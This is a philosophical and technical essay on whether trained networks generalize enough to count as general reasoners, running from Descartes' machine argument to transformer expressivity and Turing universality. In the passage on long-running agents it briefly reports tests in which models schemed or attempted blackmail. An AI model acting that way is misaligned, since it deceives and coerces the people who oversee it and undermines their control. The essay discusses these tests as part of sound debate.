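# Can trained networks generalize broadly enough to count as general reasoners?

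## What would make a trained network a general reasoner?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Engineers set these numbers through training, an automatic procedure that works from examples and scores, instead of writing the network's rules themselves. Such networks underlie today's leading AI systems, which write software and solve olympiad problems in mathematics. A network's *generalization* is how well it performs on cases that were not in its training data. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether any network generalizes broadly enough to count as a general reasoner.

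In 1637 René Descartes argued that a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of action, so no machine could act well in all the situations of life, as people can by using reason. Nobody builds a separate arrangement into trained networks for each task. But they learn their abilities from a finite body of training data, and how far those abilities extend beyond the data depends on how the networks work.

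### Weights and training

A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own numbers, called *weights*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common one, the ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, the first layers of a network for images may come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. Engineers don't specify the intermediate patterns, which emerge in training.

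Suppose a language model has to continue the words "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy", an example that Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, uses. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training compares this with the word that actually follows, "dog", and computes a *loss*, a number that is large when the model gave "dog" a low probability. Calculus then yields, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. *Gradient descent* moves every weight a little in that direction:

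new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, L is the loss and η is a small step size. Developers repeat the step over billions or trillions of examples.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a human judge or an automatic check gives each one a reward, and the procedure shifts the weights so that well-rewarded answers become more probable. It usually takes gradient steps too, but the signal comes from the rewards rather than from correct text to copy. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model on narrower material, such as radiological images. All these methods change only the weights, leaving the layout of the units and the arithmetic they perform as the engineers set them.

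After release the weights normally stay fixed as well, so whatever a model picks up in use has to reach it through its input.

### What a model can pick up with fixed weights

Most leading models are *transformers*, networks built around a mechanism called attention. For each word, the network computes how relevant every earlier word is and takes more information from the more relevant ones. In "Maria lent her brother the car and he crashed it", attention lets the network draw mainly on "car" when it processes "it".

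A transformer can also pick up a task from examples in its input, which researchers call *in-context learning*. If the input contains "lamp, pmal; stone, enots; river," a capable model continues with "revir". The weights don't change, so nothing from the examples carries over to a new conversation that doesn't include them.

*Chain of thought* is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer and can read back. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates it with a riddle about something "dark as night in the morning light" that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model answering at once said "sugar cube" and distorted the clues to fit. A model trained to write out its reasoning considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and chose a coffee bean. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026)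 points out that a transformer runs through a fixed number of layers for each word it produces, so a single pass cannot go on longer because a problem is harder. A model can work longer on a harder problem by writing down a partial result and continuing from it.

The software around a model, its *harness*, can carry notes from one session to the next. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave a model 97 simulated bank customer-service tasks, four times each, and let it write a short rule into an external store after every attempt, without changing its weights. When the model was told only whether it had succeeded, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of the same model without the store. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times. But because the tasks repeated, much of the gain may come from remembering those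 tasks rather than generalizing to new ones.

### Fresh samples and cases of a new kind

A network trained on daylight photographs of cats and dogs may do well on new daylight photographs of them, but we can't infer much from that about how it will do on night-time infrared images of the same animals. The infrared images are *out of distribution*, meaning they differ in kind from the training data.

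Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on the function x² for values of x between −3 and 3. The fit was almost perfect inside that range. But a ReLU network can only join straight pieces end to end, so it continues in a straight line past the last bend. At x = 3 the true curve has height 9 and slope 6, so the network continues roughly along 6x − 9. Its error is then about (x − 3)², which is 1 at x = 4, 9 at x = 6 and 49 at x = 10. Nothing in the output shows where the errors begin, because the network performs the same operation on both sides of that point. The function |x|, by contrast, consists of two straight pieces, so a ReLU network whose training range includes the corner continues it with almost no error at any distance.

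More data from the same range would not fix the failure on x², because many rules agree on any limited range and differ outside it. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, show this with the sine wave. Between −π and π, a certain polynomial matches the sine to within about 1 percent, but outside that range it moves rapidly away from the sine, which keeps oscillating. Their network, trained on the sine between −π and π, had an error of 0.3 percent there and 155.9 percent between π and 3π. They then trained an identical network with sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, and the error between π and 3π fell to 0.3 percent. With those inputs, the points between π and 3π lie on the same circle as the training points, so they are no longer new to the network.

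Whether a case counts as out of distribution therefore depends partly on how the network represents it. But the people who made the repair already knew that the curve repeats, and they practically gave the network the answer. Applying these examples to language models would also be unwise. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about runaway errors to networks with unbounded numerical outputs and no internal rescaling, and a language model asked for the square of 10 can write out the multiplication instead of extending a curve.

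### Standards for a general reasoner

People mean several things by general reasoning, and one system can pass on one meaning and fail on another.

The philosopher Rothschild sets a deliberately low bar for domain-general reasoning. A system meets it if it regularly draws reasonably good inferences across a wide range of the subjects people reason about, such as causes, numbers and other agents, and does so by more than memorization or something close to it. For example, when asked about a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered that the roll would move towards the low side and might fall off. This reasoning is unremarkable, but it takes some rough physics as well as grammar. Rothschild judged that models of that generation already met the standard, and concedes that the standard is anthropocentric because it defines the range of subjects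 by what people reason about.

A higher standard is competence at tasks nobody prepared the system for. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, quotes an early description of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that includes learning to solve problems the systems "didn't know about at the time of their creation". Training data now cover so many subjects that a model could comfortably meet Rothschild's standard and still do badly on this one.

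Another possible criterion is learning efficiency. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at novel tasks. Rothschild describes a similar test, which is whether a system could learn almost any existing video game to a human standard with a human amount of practice. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, deny that efficiency matters, arguing that a chess master who needed ten years is as good a player as one who needed a single year. This is true of chess but less convincing for general reasoning, because the faster learner will probably do better at the next unfamiliar game.

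Descartes' own standard, an appropriate response in every situation of life, is the most demanding of all. Read literally, it would exclude people too.

Whether a trained network counts as a general reasoner can depend on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim, while those based on psychological test batteries or skill acquisition did not. Economic definitions gave no answer without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. A single author did all the scoring, so the exact pattern should be treated with caution. The claim also leaves open which humans and which tasks to compare, and how much help and effort each side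 may use.

Humans are nevertheless the usual yardstick. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as its reference. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. The adults and the AI system would take the same tests under the same conditions, covering ten faculties such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system above the human median on all ten would already be unusual by human standards. If the ten abilities were independent, only about one person in a thousand (1 in 2¹⁰) would score that well. People who are good at one tend to be good at the others, so the real share is higher, but it must be well under half.

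Chen and colleagues argue from this unevenness that nobody should require an artificial system to be good at everything. Children and Einstein both have general intelligence, they write, and individuals fall short in different domains. The point is fair, but AI systems are uneven in a less familiar way. The *International AI Safety Report* calls their abilities "jagged" because the same system can excel on hard tests and fail at basic tasks. When a person can solve graduate-level physics problems, we know roughly what else to expect of them, but the same inference about a network is much less reliable.

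### Behaviour, process and explanation

All these standards concern what a system does. How it does this internally and whether its design explains the result are separate questions. People arguing about AI often conflate the three.

Chen and colleagues argue that we should judge machines as we judge other people, whose understanding we infer from conversation and problem-solving without looking inside their heads. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He argued that a large enough lookup table, a stored list pairing every possible input with an output, could in principle handle any task done through a keyboard, yet no one would call it intelligent. Maudlin adds that we have background reasons to think similar behaviour in humans comes from a similar process, but no such reasons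 for computers. The objection shows that good outputs do not amount to intelligence by definition, but not that any actual network works like a table. Researchers have to look inside a network to find that out.

Trained networks can sometimes reach an answer through intermediate reasoning steps. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model from the company Anthropic. Researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, headache and nausea, and the model's leading suggestion for a further symptom was visual disturbances. It could have reached that answer through a superficial association between words, so the researchers traced the activity inside the network. The description had activated an internal pattern corresponding to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, alongside patterns for rival diagnoses.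 The pre-eclampsia pattern had then activated patterns for symptoms that would confirm it. This is one prompt in one model, but the answer alone would not have revealed these steps.

Nwadike and colleagues go further and include process in their definition of reasoning, which they describe as a search through intermediate states. Starting from an input x, the system computes a state s₁, then s₂ from s₁, and so on, choosing each operation based on the previous state. It halts at the first state that meets a stopping condition for that input. A fixed routine of five steps does not qualify, because neither the choice of steps nor their number depends on the intermediate states. Recalling that an argument from lack of evidence is called an "appeal to ignorance", or linking "where the people were" with "populated areas" by association, does not qualify either.

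By this definition, a system that meets Rothschild's standard is still not reasoning if its good answers come from association. The definition captures what hard mathematics requires, but it seems too narrow for reasoning in general. Someone who sees rain and concludes that a friend without an umbrella will get wet has taken a single step, and most of us would call that an inference. The definition is also hard to test, because a written chain of thought may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Nwadike and colleagues suggest altering a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes.

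Explanation is harder to find than either. The curves show what it would look like. A ReLU network fits x² inside its training range because plentiful data pulled its straight pieces close to the curve; nothing in its design favours squares. When such a network continues |x| correctly far outside the range, its design explains the success, because it can produce only straight pieces and |x| is made of them. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar demand in arguing against neural networks, saying that a theory of mind should explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Such explanations are scarce for large language models. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, admitted that "we do not understand why we were successful" in an account of their work by Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego.

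## Why did Descartes think no machine could respond well to everything?

Descartes gave his argument in a short passage in Part V of *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He credited machinery with an unusually wide range of abilities. In his physiology, nerves are tiny tubes that carry a fine vapour, called the animal spirits, from the brain to the muscles. When something touches the skin or strikes the eye, a fibre tightens, opens a pore in the brain and sends the vapour down a particular route. The philosopher Michael Wheeler notes in *God's Machines* (2008) that Descartes thought this system could do much without help from the mind, including digestion, sleep, appetite, storing memories and moving the limbs.

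Descartes then imagined machines that looked and moved like people, and offered two tests to tell them apart from us, one of language and one of action. Such machines might utter words that suit what we do to them, asking what we want when we touch them in one place and crying out in pain when we touch them in another. But Descartes found it "not conceivable" that they could arrange words in different ways to answer whatever is said in their presence, "as the dullest of men can do". They might also do some things as well as we do or better, but they would inevitably fail at others, and these failures would show that they acted from "the disposition of their organs" and not from understanding. He meant that their working parts are arranged to produce certain behaviour in certain circumstances. He called reason, by contrast, "a universal instrument which can be used in all kinds of situations".

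The argument behind the tests runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine acts only from the disposition of its organs.
2. Each kind of action needs its own disposition.
3. Life presents so many kinds of situation that no machine could hold enough dispositions for all of them.
4. So no machine could act in all of life's situations as reason makes us act.

Since people do manage this, Descartes concluded that something besides their organs must guide them. Wheeler thinks the language test is only a special case of the action test, because Descartes never mentions speech in his explanation for both.

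### What counted as a machine

Wheeler separates three things Descartes could mean by "machine". In the widest sense, a machine is any material system that runs by blind physical causes, including the whole physical universe. In a narrower sense, it must also be able to work correctly or incorrectly. A broken clock obeys the laws of mechanics as strictly as a working one, so we can't tell from physics alone what is wrong with it. In the narrowest sense, a machine must also be a special-purpose system, which behaves suitably only within a limited range of tasks, or a collection of such systems working together. Descartes thought every actual machine with a function was of this third kind, though Wheeler argues that he could conceive of one that was not.

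Descartes allowed the body's machinery to learn a little, so his phrase "some particular disposition for each particular action" need not mean a fixed lookup table. As the spirits flow through the brain, they alter its structure, which changes how the body responds next time. Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, cites a letter of 1630 in which Descartes reckons that a dog whipped five or six times to the sound of a violin would howl and run away on hearing the music again. A fixed table from sounds to movements would give the same response to the violin before and after the whippings. We therefore can't refute Descartes' argument just by pointing to a machine that learns something.

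Descartes called a general machine *moralement impossible*, a weaker claim than logical impossibility. Moral certainty was a term for the confidence we have in matters we never normally doubt, although they could conceivably be false. Wheeler follows John Cottingham, one of Descartes' translators, in reading the phrase as "impossible for all practical purposes". On this reading, the conclusion is an empirical prediction based on seventeenth-century machines, and better machines could prove it wrong. The words "not conceivable" in the language test fit this reading poorly, but if speech is a special case of action, the weaker wording has to apply to both.

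### One mechanism for each kind of task

Descartes's argument depends mostly on the premise that each kind of action needs its own disposition. A machine doesn't need many parts just because it has to handle many situations. An adding machine with eight number wheels can add any of the 10¹⁶ pairs of eight-digit numbers by repeating one small carrying mechanism. Descartes therefore has to claim that different kinds of situation cannot share a mechanism in this way, so that the number of parts grows with the number of kinds.

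Descartes had little reason to doubt his premise. The clocks and automata of his day each did one job or a few, and the universal computer, a single machine that can carry out any procedure written as a program, was three centuries away. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) extends this universality to language models that generate text step by step. Because such a mechanism is possible in principle, Descartes' premise loses its support as a claim about all machines, but this doesn't show whether a particular network has acquired anything so general.

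Morioka (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Philosophy*, states the premise in terms of design, saying that a machine combines abilities that apply only to the situations its creator could imagine when building it. This describes an automaton better than a trained network, whose engineers supply data and a score but never list the situations it should handle. For networks, the premise would have to be that training produces a set of separate dispositions, each tied to the kind of example that produced it. Gradient descent neither guarantees that outcome nor rules it out.

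Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, regards current networks as static function approximators that cannot restructure themselves, and concludes that no increase in scale will make them generally intelligent. This claim is stronger than Descartes's, which was only that a general machine was practically impossible, and Bui defends it mainly by conceptual argument. Being static is also less limiting than it sounds, because a fixed function can respond differently in different contexts if the context is part of its input. In-context learning depends on this. The function's generality depends on how many contexts it handles well, and we can't infer that from its being fixed.

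### Reason as a suite of skills

Another way to resist Descartes is to accept that machines are collections of special-purpose parts and argue that people are too. Wheeler points out that the phrase "all kinds of situations" can mean many different situations rather than every possible one, just as a losing cricket team can have "all kinds of problems" without having every problem there is. If Descartes' phrase means only that, human reason could be a broad but incomplete collection of specialized skills and tricks, and a machine with enough special-purpose parts could match it.

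This reply is attractive, and it avoids the flattering assumption that even the dullest people can cope with everything. But Wheeler thinks it is too hasty. Someone who smells smoke while cooking and hears a child cry in the next room must switch tasks within seconds, and a set of separate skills doesn't explain what selects the right one. If a general-purpose mechanism selects it, the explanation again depends on a universal instrument, and it again faces the frame problem of how a mechanism finds what is relevant among all the information it has.

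Wheeler tentatively suggested a type of network in which simulated gases spread among the units and change how they respond, so that the whole arrangement shifts without a central chooser. Researchers had used such networks to control mobile robots in simple tasks, but he knew of no conclusive evidence that the networks could switch from one context to another. In 2008 he judged Descartes' challenge "essentially unanswered". In transformers, which appeared in 2017, the input also changes which information the network draws on, and no engineer programs a chooser to assign each question to a skill. Transformers are a better candidate than the networks Wheeler suggested, because a single transformer can move from cookery to contract law in one conversation.

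### What passing or failing the tests would prove

If Descartes was predicting that no machine would ever hold an ordinary conversation, he was wrong. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) observes that language models appear to do what he called inconceivable. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that they break a practical association between language and thought, which held only because machines could not sustain varied conversation until recently. Rothschild, who credits such models with domain-general reasoning, points out that Descartes and Alan Turing both treated intelligent conversation as a mark of reason.

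Newman would not accept that this refutes Descartes, because on his reading the tests can show that something is a machine but never that it has a mind. Descartes believed that machinery could imitate the effects of reason, and that God could build far better imitations than any craftsman. But he absolutely ruled out that a machine, having no thoughts, could use words *in order to* express them. The "practical impossibility" is a separate and weaker claim about how many dispositions would fit into a machine with a human body.

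Newman calls the procedure unmasking and illustrates it with a digger wasp, whose routine looks like forethought. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the threshold and inspects again, and one wasp did so forty times. The argument is by contradiction. If reason guided the wasp, she should adapt when circumstances change, because reason is a universal instrument. She doesn't, so we should reject the supposition that reason guides her.

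On this view, brilliant performance can even count against a machine. The essayist Michel de Montaigne had argued that animals must have faculties equal to or better than ours wherever they surpass us. Descartes replied that if their skill came from reason, they would outdo us at everything. Since they don't, he concluded that it must come from mechanism, just as a clock tells the time better than our judgement does. Critics of AI today are interested in the same mix of excellence and failure. According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, AI systems do extremely well until they fail, often unexpectedly.

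Morioka doubted LaMDA, a Google chatbot that an engineer declared conscious in 2022, because of an answer that exposed it as a machine. LaMDA said that it meditated by sitting quietly for a while every day. Since it had no body, Morioka concluded that it was summarizing or quoting something a human had written about meditation. Chatbots are now harder to expose. In 2025 Jones and Bergen reported that language models pass Turing's test, in which a judge converses with a hidden human and a hidden machine and must identify the machine.

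Descartes thought uneven performance would show that a machine worked by mechanism alone, without reason. This inference is weaker than he supposed because it assumes that reason works evenly wherever it exists. People's abilities also have surprising gaps, and if Wheeler is even partly right that reason is a suite of skills, a gap in one ability does not show that reason is absent from the others. Finding a gap in a network is still useful because it shows that a particular ability is narrower than it appeared.

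### Speech that nothing in the surroundings fixes

Géraud de Cordemoy, a follower of Descartes, extended the language test in 1668 to require more than fitting answers. Carchidi (2024) quotes his conditions in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*. Cordemoy wanted a body to make signs that had no necessary connection with its own state. The signs should agree with those he used for his own thoughts and give him new ideas that related to what was already in his mind. If one remark followed another in this way, he thought it would be unreasonable to deny that the speaker was like himself.

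The linguist Noam Chomsky revived these observations in *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966) under the name "the creative aspect of language use". He argued that ordinary speech combines three properties. It is unbounded, since a speaker can produce any number of different sentences. It is free of any fixed stimulus. When two friends walk past a bakery, one may say that the bread smells good or that her brother ought to leave his job, and nothing in the street determines which. And it is appropriate, because her friend can see the point of the remark and reply to it. The properties have to occur together. A program that strings sentences together at random has the first two properties but not the third, and a smoke alarm responds appropriately but only to smoke.

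Linguists could explain only part of this. The theory of computation, developed in the 1930s, showed how a finite set of rules can generate infinitely many sentences. This gave linguists a scientific account of *productivity*, the capacity to produce and understand an unlimited number of expressions from finite parts. They still could not explain how people choose what to say on a given occasion, which Chomsky calls a mystery.

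Carchidi builds on this division in *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* (2026). He argues that language models have acquired productivity, which commentators mistake for creativity. In Chomsky's terms, he holds, a model is impelled to act and never inclined, because it produces output only when it receives an input, and the output depends on that input. He considers its remarks appropriate only in a functional sense, since developers have shaped successive models until their outputs suited human purposes. He therefore counts even an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős as productivity. In 2024 he had argued that models were unbounded only in a weak sense, since they recombined words without a clear capacity for thought behind them. In the 2026 paper he grants them "remarkable productive capacities" and bases his argument on what triggers their output.

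### Could anyone observe that speech is uncaused?

The argument that stimuli don't control what people say goes back to Chomsky's 1959 review of the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Skinner had explained utterances as responses controlled by stimuli, so that a red chair might prompt someone to say "red" or "chair". Chomsky objected that this theory predicts nothing, because we find out which property was the stimulus only when we hear the response. Carchidi argues that language models don't raise this problem, because we can identify the prompt in advance and be sure that an output will follow.

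But this compares our ability to predict *that* a model will respond with our inability to predict *what* a person will say, which was Chomsky's complaint. We can't predict much of what a model will say either. A request for a short story, for example, tells us little about the story the model will write. Carchidi could answer that the input still determines the output. In a strict sense it does, because the same weights run on the same input with the same random draws and identical arithmetic produce the same words. The equivalent experiment has never been done on a person, because nobody can restore a speaker to an earlier state and ask again. Our failure to find the causes of ordinary remarks therefore doesn't show that they have none.

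Carchidi anticipates the reply that human speech has causes too complex to trace. He objects that this reply assumes what is in dispute, and that complexity would not explain why the words we choose make sense to other people. The first objection is fair, but it applies equally to the claim that speech is uncaused. On the second, linguistics has not explained why our words make sense to others, but that is weak evidence that speech has no cause. The philosopher Georges Rey takes the opposite view, that human speech is just as "compelled" as the motions of a machine. We cannot tell which of them is right from conversation. Newman points out that we can imagine a machine designed to start conversations at intervals, with no trigger in its surroundings, and a listener would find it as spontaneous as anyone else. Carchidi replies to a similar suggestion that random behaviour isn't enough, since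 the remarks must also be appropriate. He is right, but a language model started at a random moment could well say something appropriate.

Agents, which are models that a harness lets act in a loop, make the dependence on prompts harder to identify. Carchidi discusses Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, the agents had written more than 120,000 posts, including some about forming unions and about a religion called Crustafarianism. He argues that people had to register the agents and direct them to subjects, and that a timer called a heartbeat prompted them to take part. On his account, the agents' behaviour is still a function of its inputs, even when time passes between an instruction and the resulting action.

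The longer an agent runs, the less the original request explains what it does. If someone asks an agent on Monday to make a program faster, by Wednesday it may be dealing with an error message from a test it wrote itself, in code it wrote the day before. Monday's request explains why the agent is running at all, but very little of what it does on Wednesday. Calling the request the controlling stimulus repeats the mistake Chomsky accused Skinner of making, which was to pick out a stimulus after seeing the response. Long running times don't prove anything about inclination either, since a clock also runs for days. Stronger evidence would be an agent that adopted aims that weren't in its instructions. Some researchers believe they have seen hints of this in tests where models schemed or attempted blackmail. Carchidi counts these as malfunctions, and says the tests are possible only because the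 model cannot choose otherwise. But psychologists also produce predictable behaviour in people by arranging the situation, and few of them conclude that their subjects had no choice.

It is hard to see what a model could do to satisfy Carchidi. He counts a useful result as functional and a harmful one as a malfunction, and he says the relation between input and output would be the same even if the model knew its proof was correct. Descartes offered a test that an observer could apply from outside. Carchidi has turned it into a thesis about where behaviour originates. That thesis may be true, but better performance can't count as evidence against it.

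Unprompted thought also has less to do with general reasoning than it seems. Descartes' language test asks for apt answers to whatever is said in the machine's presence, so it tests how well the machine responds. The demand for unprompted thought is clearer in Cordemoy, and in letters where Descartes complains that animals make signs only of their passions. In Descartes' account of hunger, activity in the nerves of the stomach starts the search for food, and reason, if it comes in at all, revises or stops what the body has begun. *Against Coercion* (2026) draws a similar line between starting an action and responding to reasons. It treats the fact that every animal that can plan can also start actions as an accident of evolution, and describes language models as capable of deep rational analysis in text but passive in execution. A system could therefore respond well to everything put to it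 even if it never acted without a prompt.

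## Can a fixed mechanism handle an unbounded range of situations?

Descartes assumed that a machine needs more parts for each new kind of task. The carrying mechanism in an adding machine shows how much repetition can save. A table listing the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers needs 10²⁰ entries, because each number can take 10¹⁰ values. Reading it at a billion entries a second would take more than 3,000 years. Children instead learn to add one column at a time. Each column has two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases. For example, 7 plus 8 with a carry of 1 gives 6 and a new carry of 1. With eleven-digit numbers, the full table becomes a hundred times larger, but the 200 cases stay the same and the child works through one more column.

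The carry rule for addition is a small table with 200 entries. It works on numbers of any length because the same entries apply in every column and the carry holds everything the next column needs from the earlier ones. A fixed mechanism can therefore handle any number of cases if they break down into steps it can repeat and it has somewhere to store intermediate results.

### A table for conversation

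A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 20,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁰, possible inputs of 100 words. Most are gibberish, but a table of the sensible ones would still be enormous. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that uses such a table to hold a conversation. Programmers list every exchange that two people could type in an hour in which one side's remarks are all sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed exchanges that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. After the judge replies, the machine looks for exchanges that begin with all three sentences, and it continues this way for the rest of the conversation.

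This machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block said it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it. Maudlin's objection to judging AI systems by their answers alone rests on the same idea. But Block thought a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people had built it.

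Block knew that his table would be far too large to build. He started from an estimate that English has 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed a hundred sentences for an hour of conversation. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible exchanges, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition of intelligence.

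In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006) grants this and asks whether the table could physically exist. English is so predictable that each word carries only about five bits of information, as much as a choice among 32 equally likely words. That leaves about 10¹⁵⁰ likely 100-word inputs instead of 10⁴³⁰. Physicists' estimates suggest that the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits, which Shieber generously rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. A table of that size could cover only about 670 bits of conversation, or about 140 words, which people speak in under a minute.

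Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, also allows for the time signals need to cross the machine's storage. A table as big as the universe would be useless in conversation, because an answer would take billions of years to arrive even at the speed of light. The longest test a memorizing machine could pass then falls to about 27 seconds, or 18 under a stricter physical limit on storage. Building a bigger machine hardly helps, since doubling the storage adds only one bit of conversation, a fifth of a word.

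A judge doesn't need to try every possible question. If the judge draws a thousand questions at random and the machine answers more than three quarters of them sensibly, the chance that it could handle fewer than half of all possible questions is around one in 10²⁷. A machine that passes must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, says that this reasoning defeats only Block's argument, and that another objection to the Turing test might still succeed.

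A trained network with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or about 2⁴⁴. A lookup table of that size, with one bit per answer, would cover inputs of about nine words. A network of this size that responds sensibly to new hundred-word requests must therefore be using regularities among them.

But those regularities may be much shallower than the carry rule. Block thought that a few stored conversations and a bag of tricks might match an ordinary person's performance in a Turing test. His example was Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist. Given "My father is afraid of everybody", it picked out "father" as the most important word and returned a stock question about fathers. Even if we rule out the table, a network may have learned tricks like this, real understanding, or something in between.

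### One machine for every procedure

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. It is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed rule determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. To add one to a binary number, for example, such a machine starts at the right-hand end. If it reads 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. This turns 1011 into 1100, and the same rules work for numbers of any length.

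Turing then noticed that the rules of any such machine can be written as symbols. He showed how to build a *universal* machine that reads another machine's rules from its tape and carries them out. Universal machines can be very small. The proof in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* uses one with 15 states and 2 symbols, so it needs at most 30 rules. Ordinary computers work on the same principle. We give them a new task by putting a new program into memory, without adding parts.

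According to the Church-Turing thesis, a universal machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure, given enough time and tape. Nobody can strictly prove this, because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal notion, but every precise definition that mathematicians have proposed leads to the same result. If reasoning is such a procedure, a universal machine with the right program can reason. Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. People have no reliable method for that either, so this limit gives us little reason to think human reasoning can do more than a machine.

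But the machine needs the right program. If every kind of situation required its own program, written in advance, Descartes could restate his argument with programs in place of organs. A general reasoner would have to find a suitable procedure itself for each new situation.

### What a transformer can compute

A transformer that answers immediately is far from universal, because its fixed number of layers can't fit a long chain of steps that each depend on the last. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey attempts to make this limit precise. Nearly all known results place a single pass through a transformer inside TC⁰, the class of problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers of simple logic gates, some of which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's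 length.

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups many times. You can easily follow the ball by watching each swap and remembering where it is. A transformer with a fixed number of layers, even with ideal weights, cannot do this reliably in a single pass for every number of swaps. It also cannot always tell whether one-way streets connect two points on a map. Both limits depend on conjectures that most complexity theorists accept. Making the layers wider doesn't help in practice, according to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), because the width would have to grow faster than any power of the input length. Adding layers works better. The network can solve the street problem if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length, which means that doubling the input adds only a constant number of layers.

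Writing out intermediate steps helps in a similar way. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a given number of steps adds:

| Steps written for an input of length n | Steps when n = 1,000 | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | About 10 | Little or nothing more |
| About n | About 1,000 | Following the ball, or any other process with a fixed number of states |
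| About n² | About 1,000,000 | Deciding whether one-way streets connect two points |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Depends on the power | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in such a number of steps |

In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each word the network writes records one step of a Turing machine. The network determines what a tape square currently holds by finding the last word that recorded a write to that square. The proof assumes an idealized form of attention, a slightly modified network, and numbers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text. It shows that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also expect that running a large model for so many steps would often be impractical.

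Still, the effect is visible in real models. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment on school mathematics problems. A model with 6 billion weights solved 20.6 percent of them when it wrote out its working, but only 5.2 percent when trained to answer immediately. Later models that write out their working solve nearly all of these problems.

Full universality also requires unlimited memory. Earlier proofs provided it by assuming numbers of unlimited precision, but real models use numbers of about 16 bits and can read only a limited amount of text at a time. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* puts the memory in the text instead. The model reads two symbols at the start of a long string and writes one or two more at the end, and then the reading window moves forward by one symbol. The string can grow without limit, even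 though the model reads only a small piece at a time.

A known system of 1,857 rules of this kind can imitate a universal Turing machine. The researchers wrote all the rules into the instructions for Llama 4, an open model from Meta, switched off the randomness in its answers, and checked that it applied every rule correctly. No other case can come up, so these checks prove that the model can carry out any computation, given enough time and storage for the string.

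The researchers then got the same result from untrained networks with random weights, training only a code for translating symbols into and out of the network. So universality can't distinguish a capable model from a useless one. On their account, training makes a model easier to program, because people can tell it what to do in ordinary language. They also argue that when a language model fails at a task, the cause is the prompt and not a built-in limit on what the model can compute. That is true in principle, but if the successful prompt has to spell out the whole procedure, as it did for Llama 4, whoever wrote the prompt did the reasoning.

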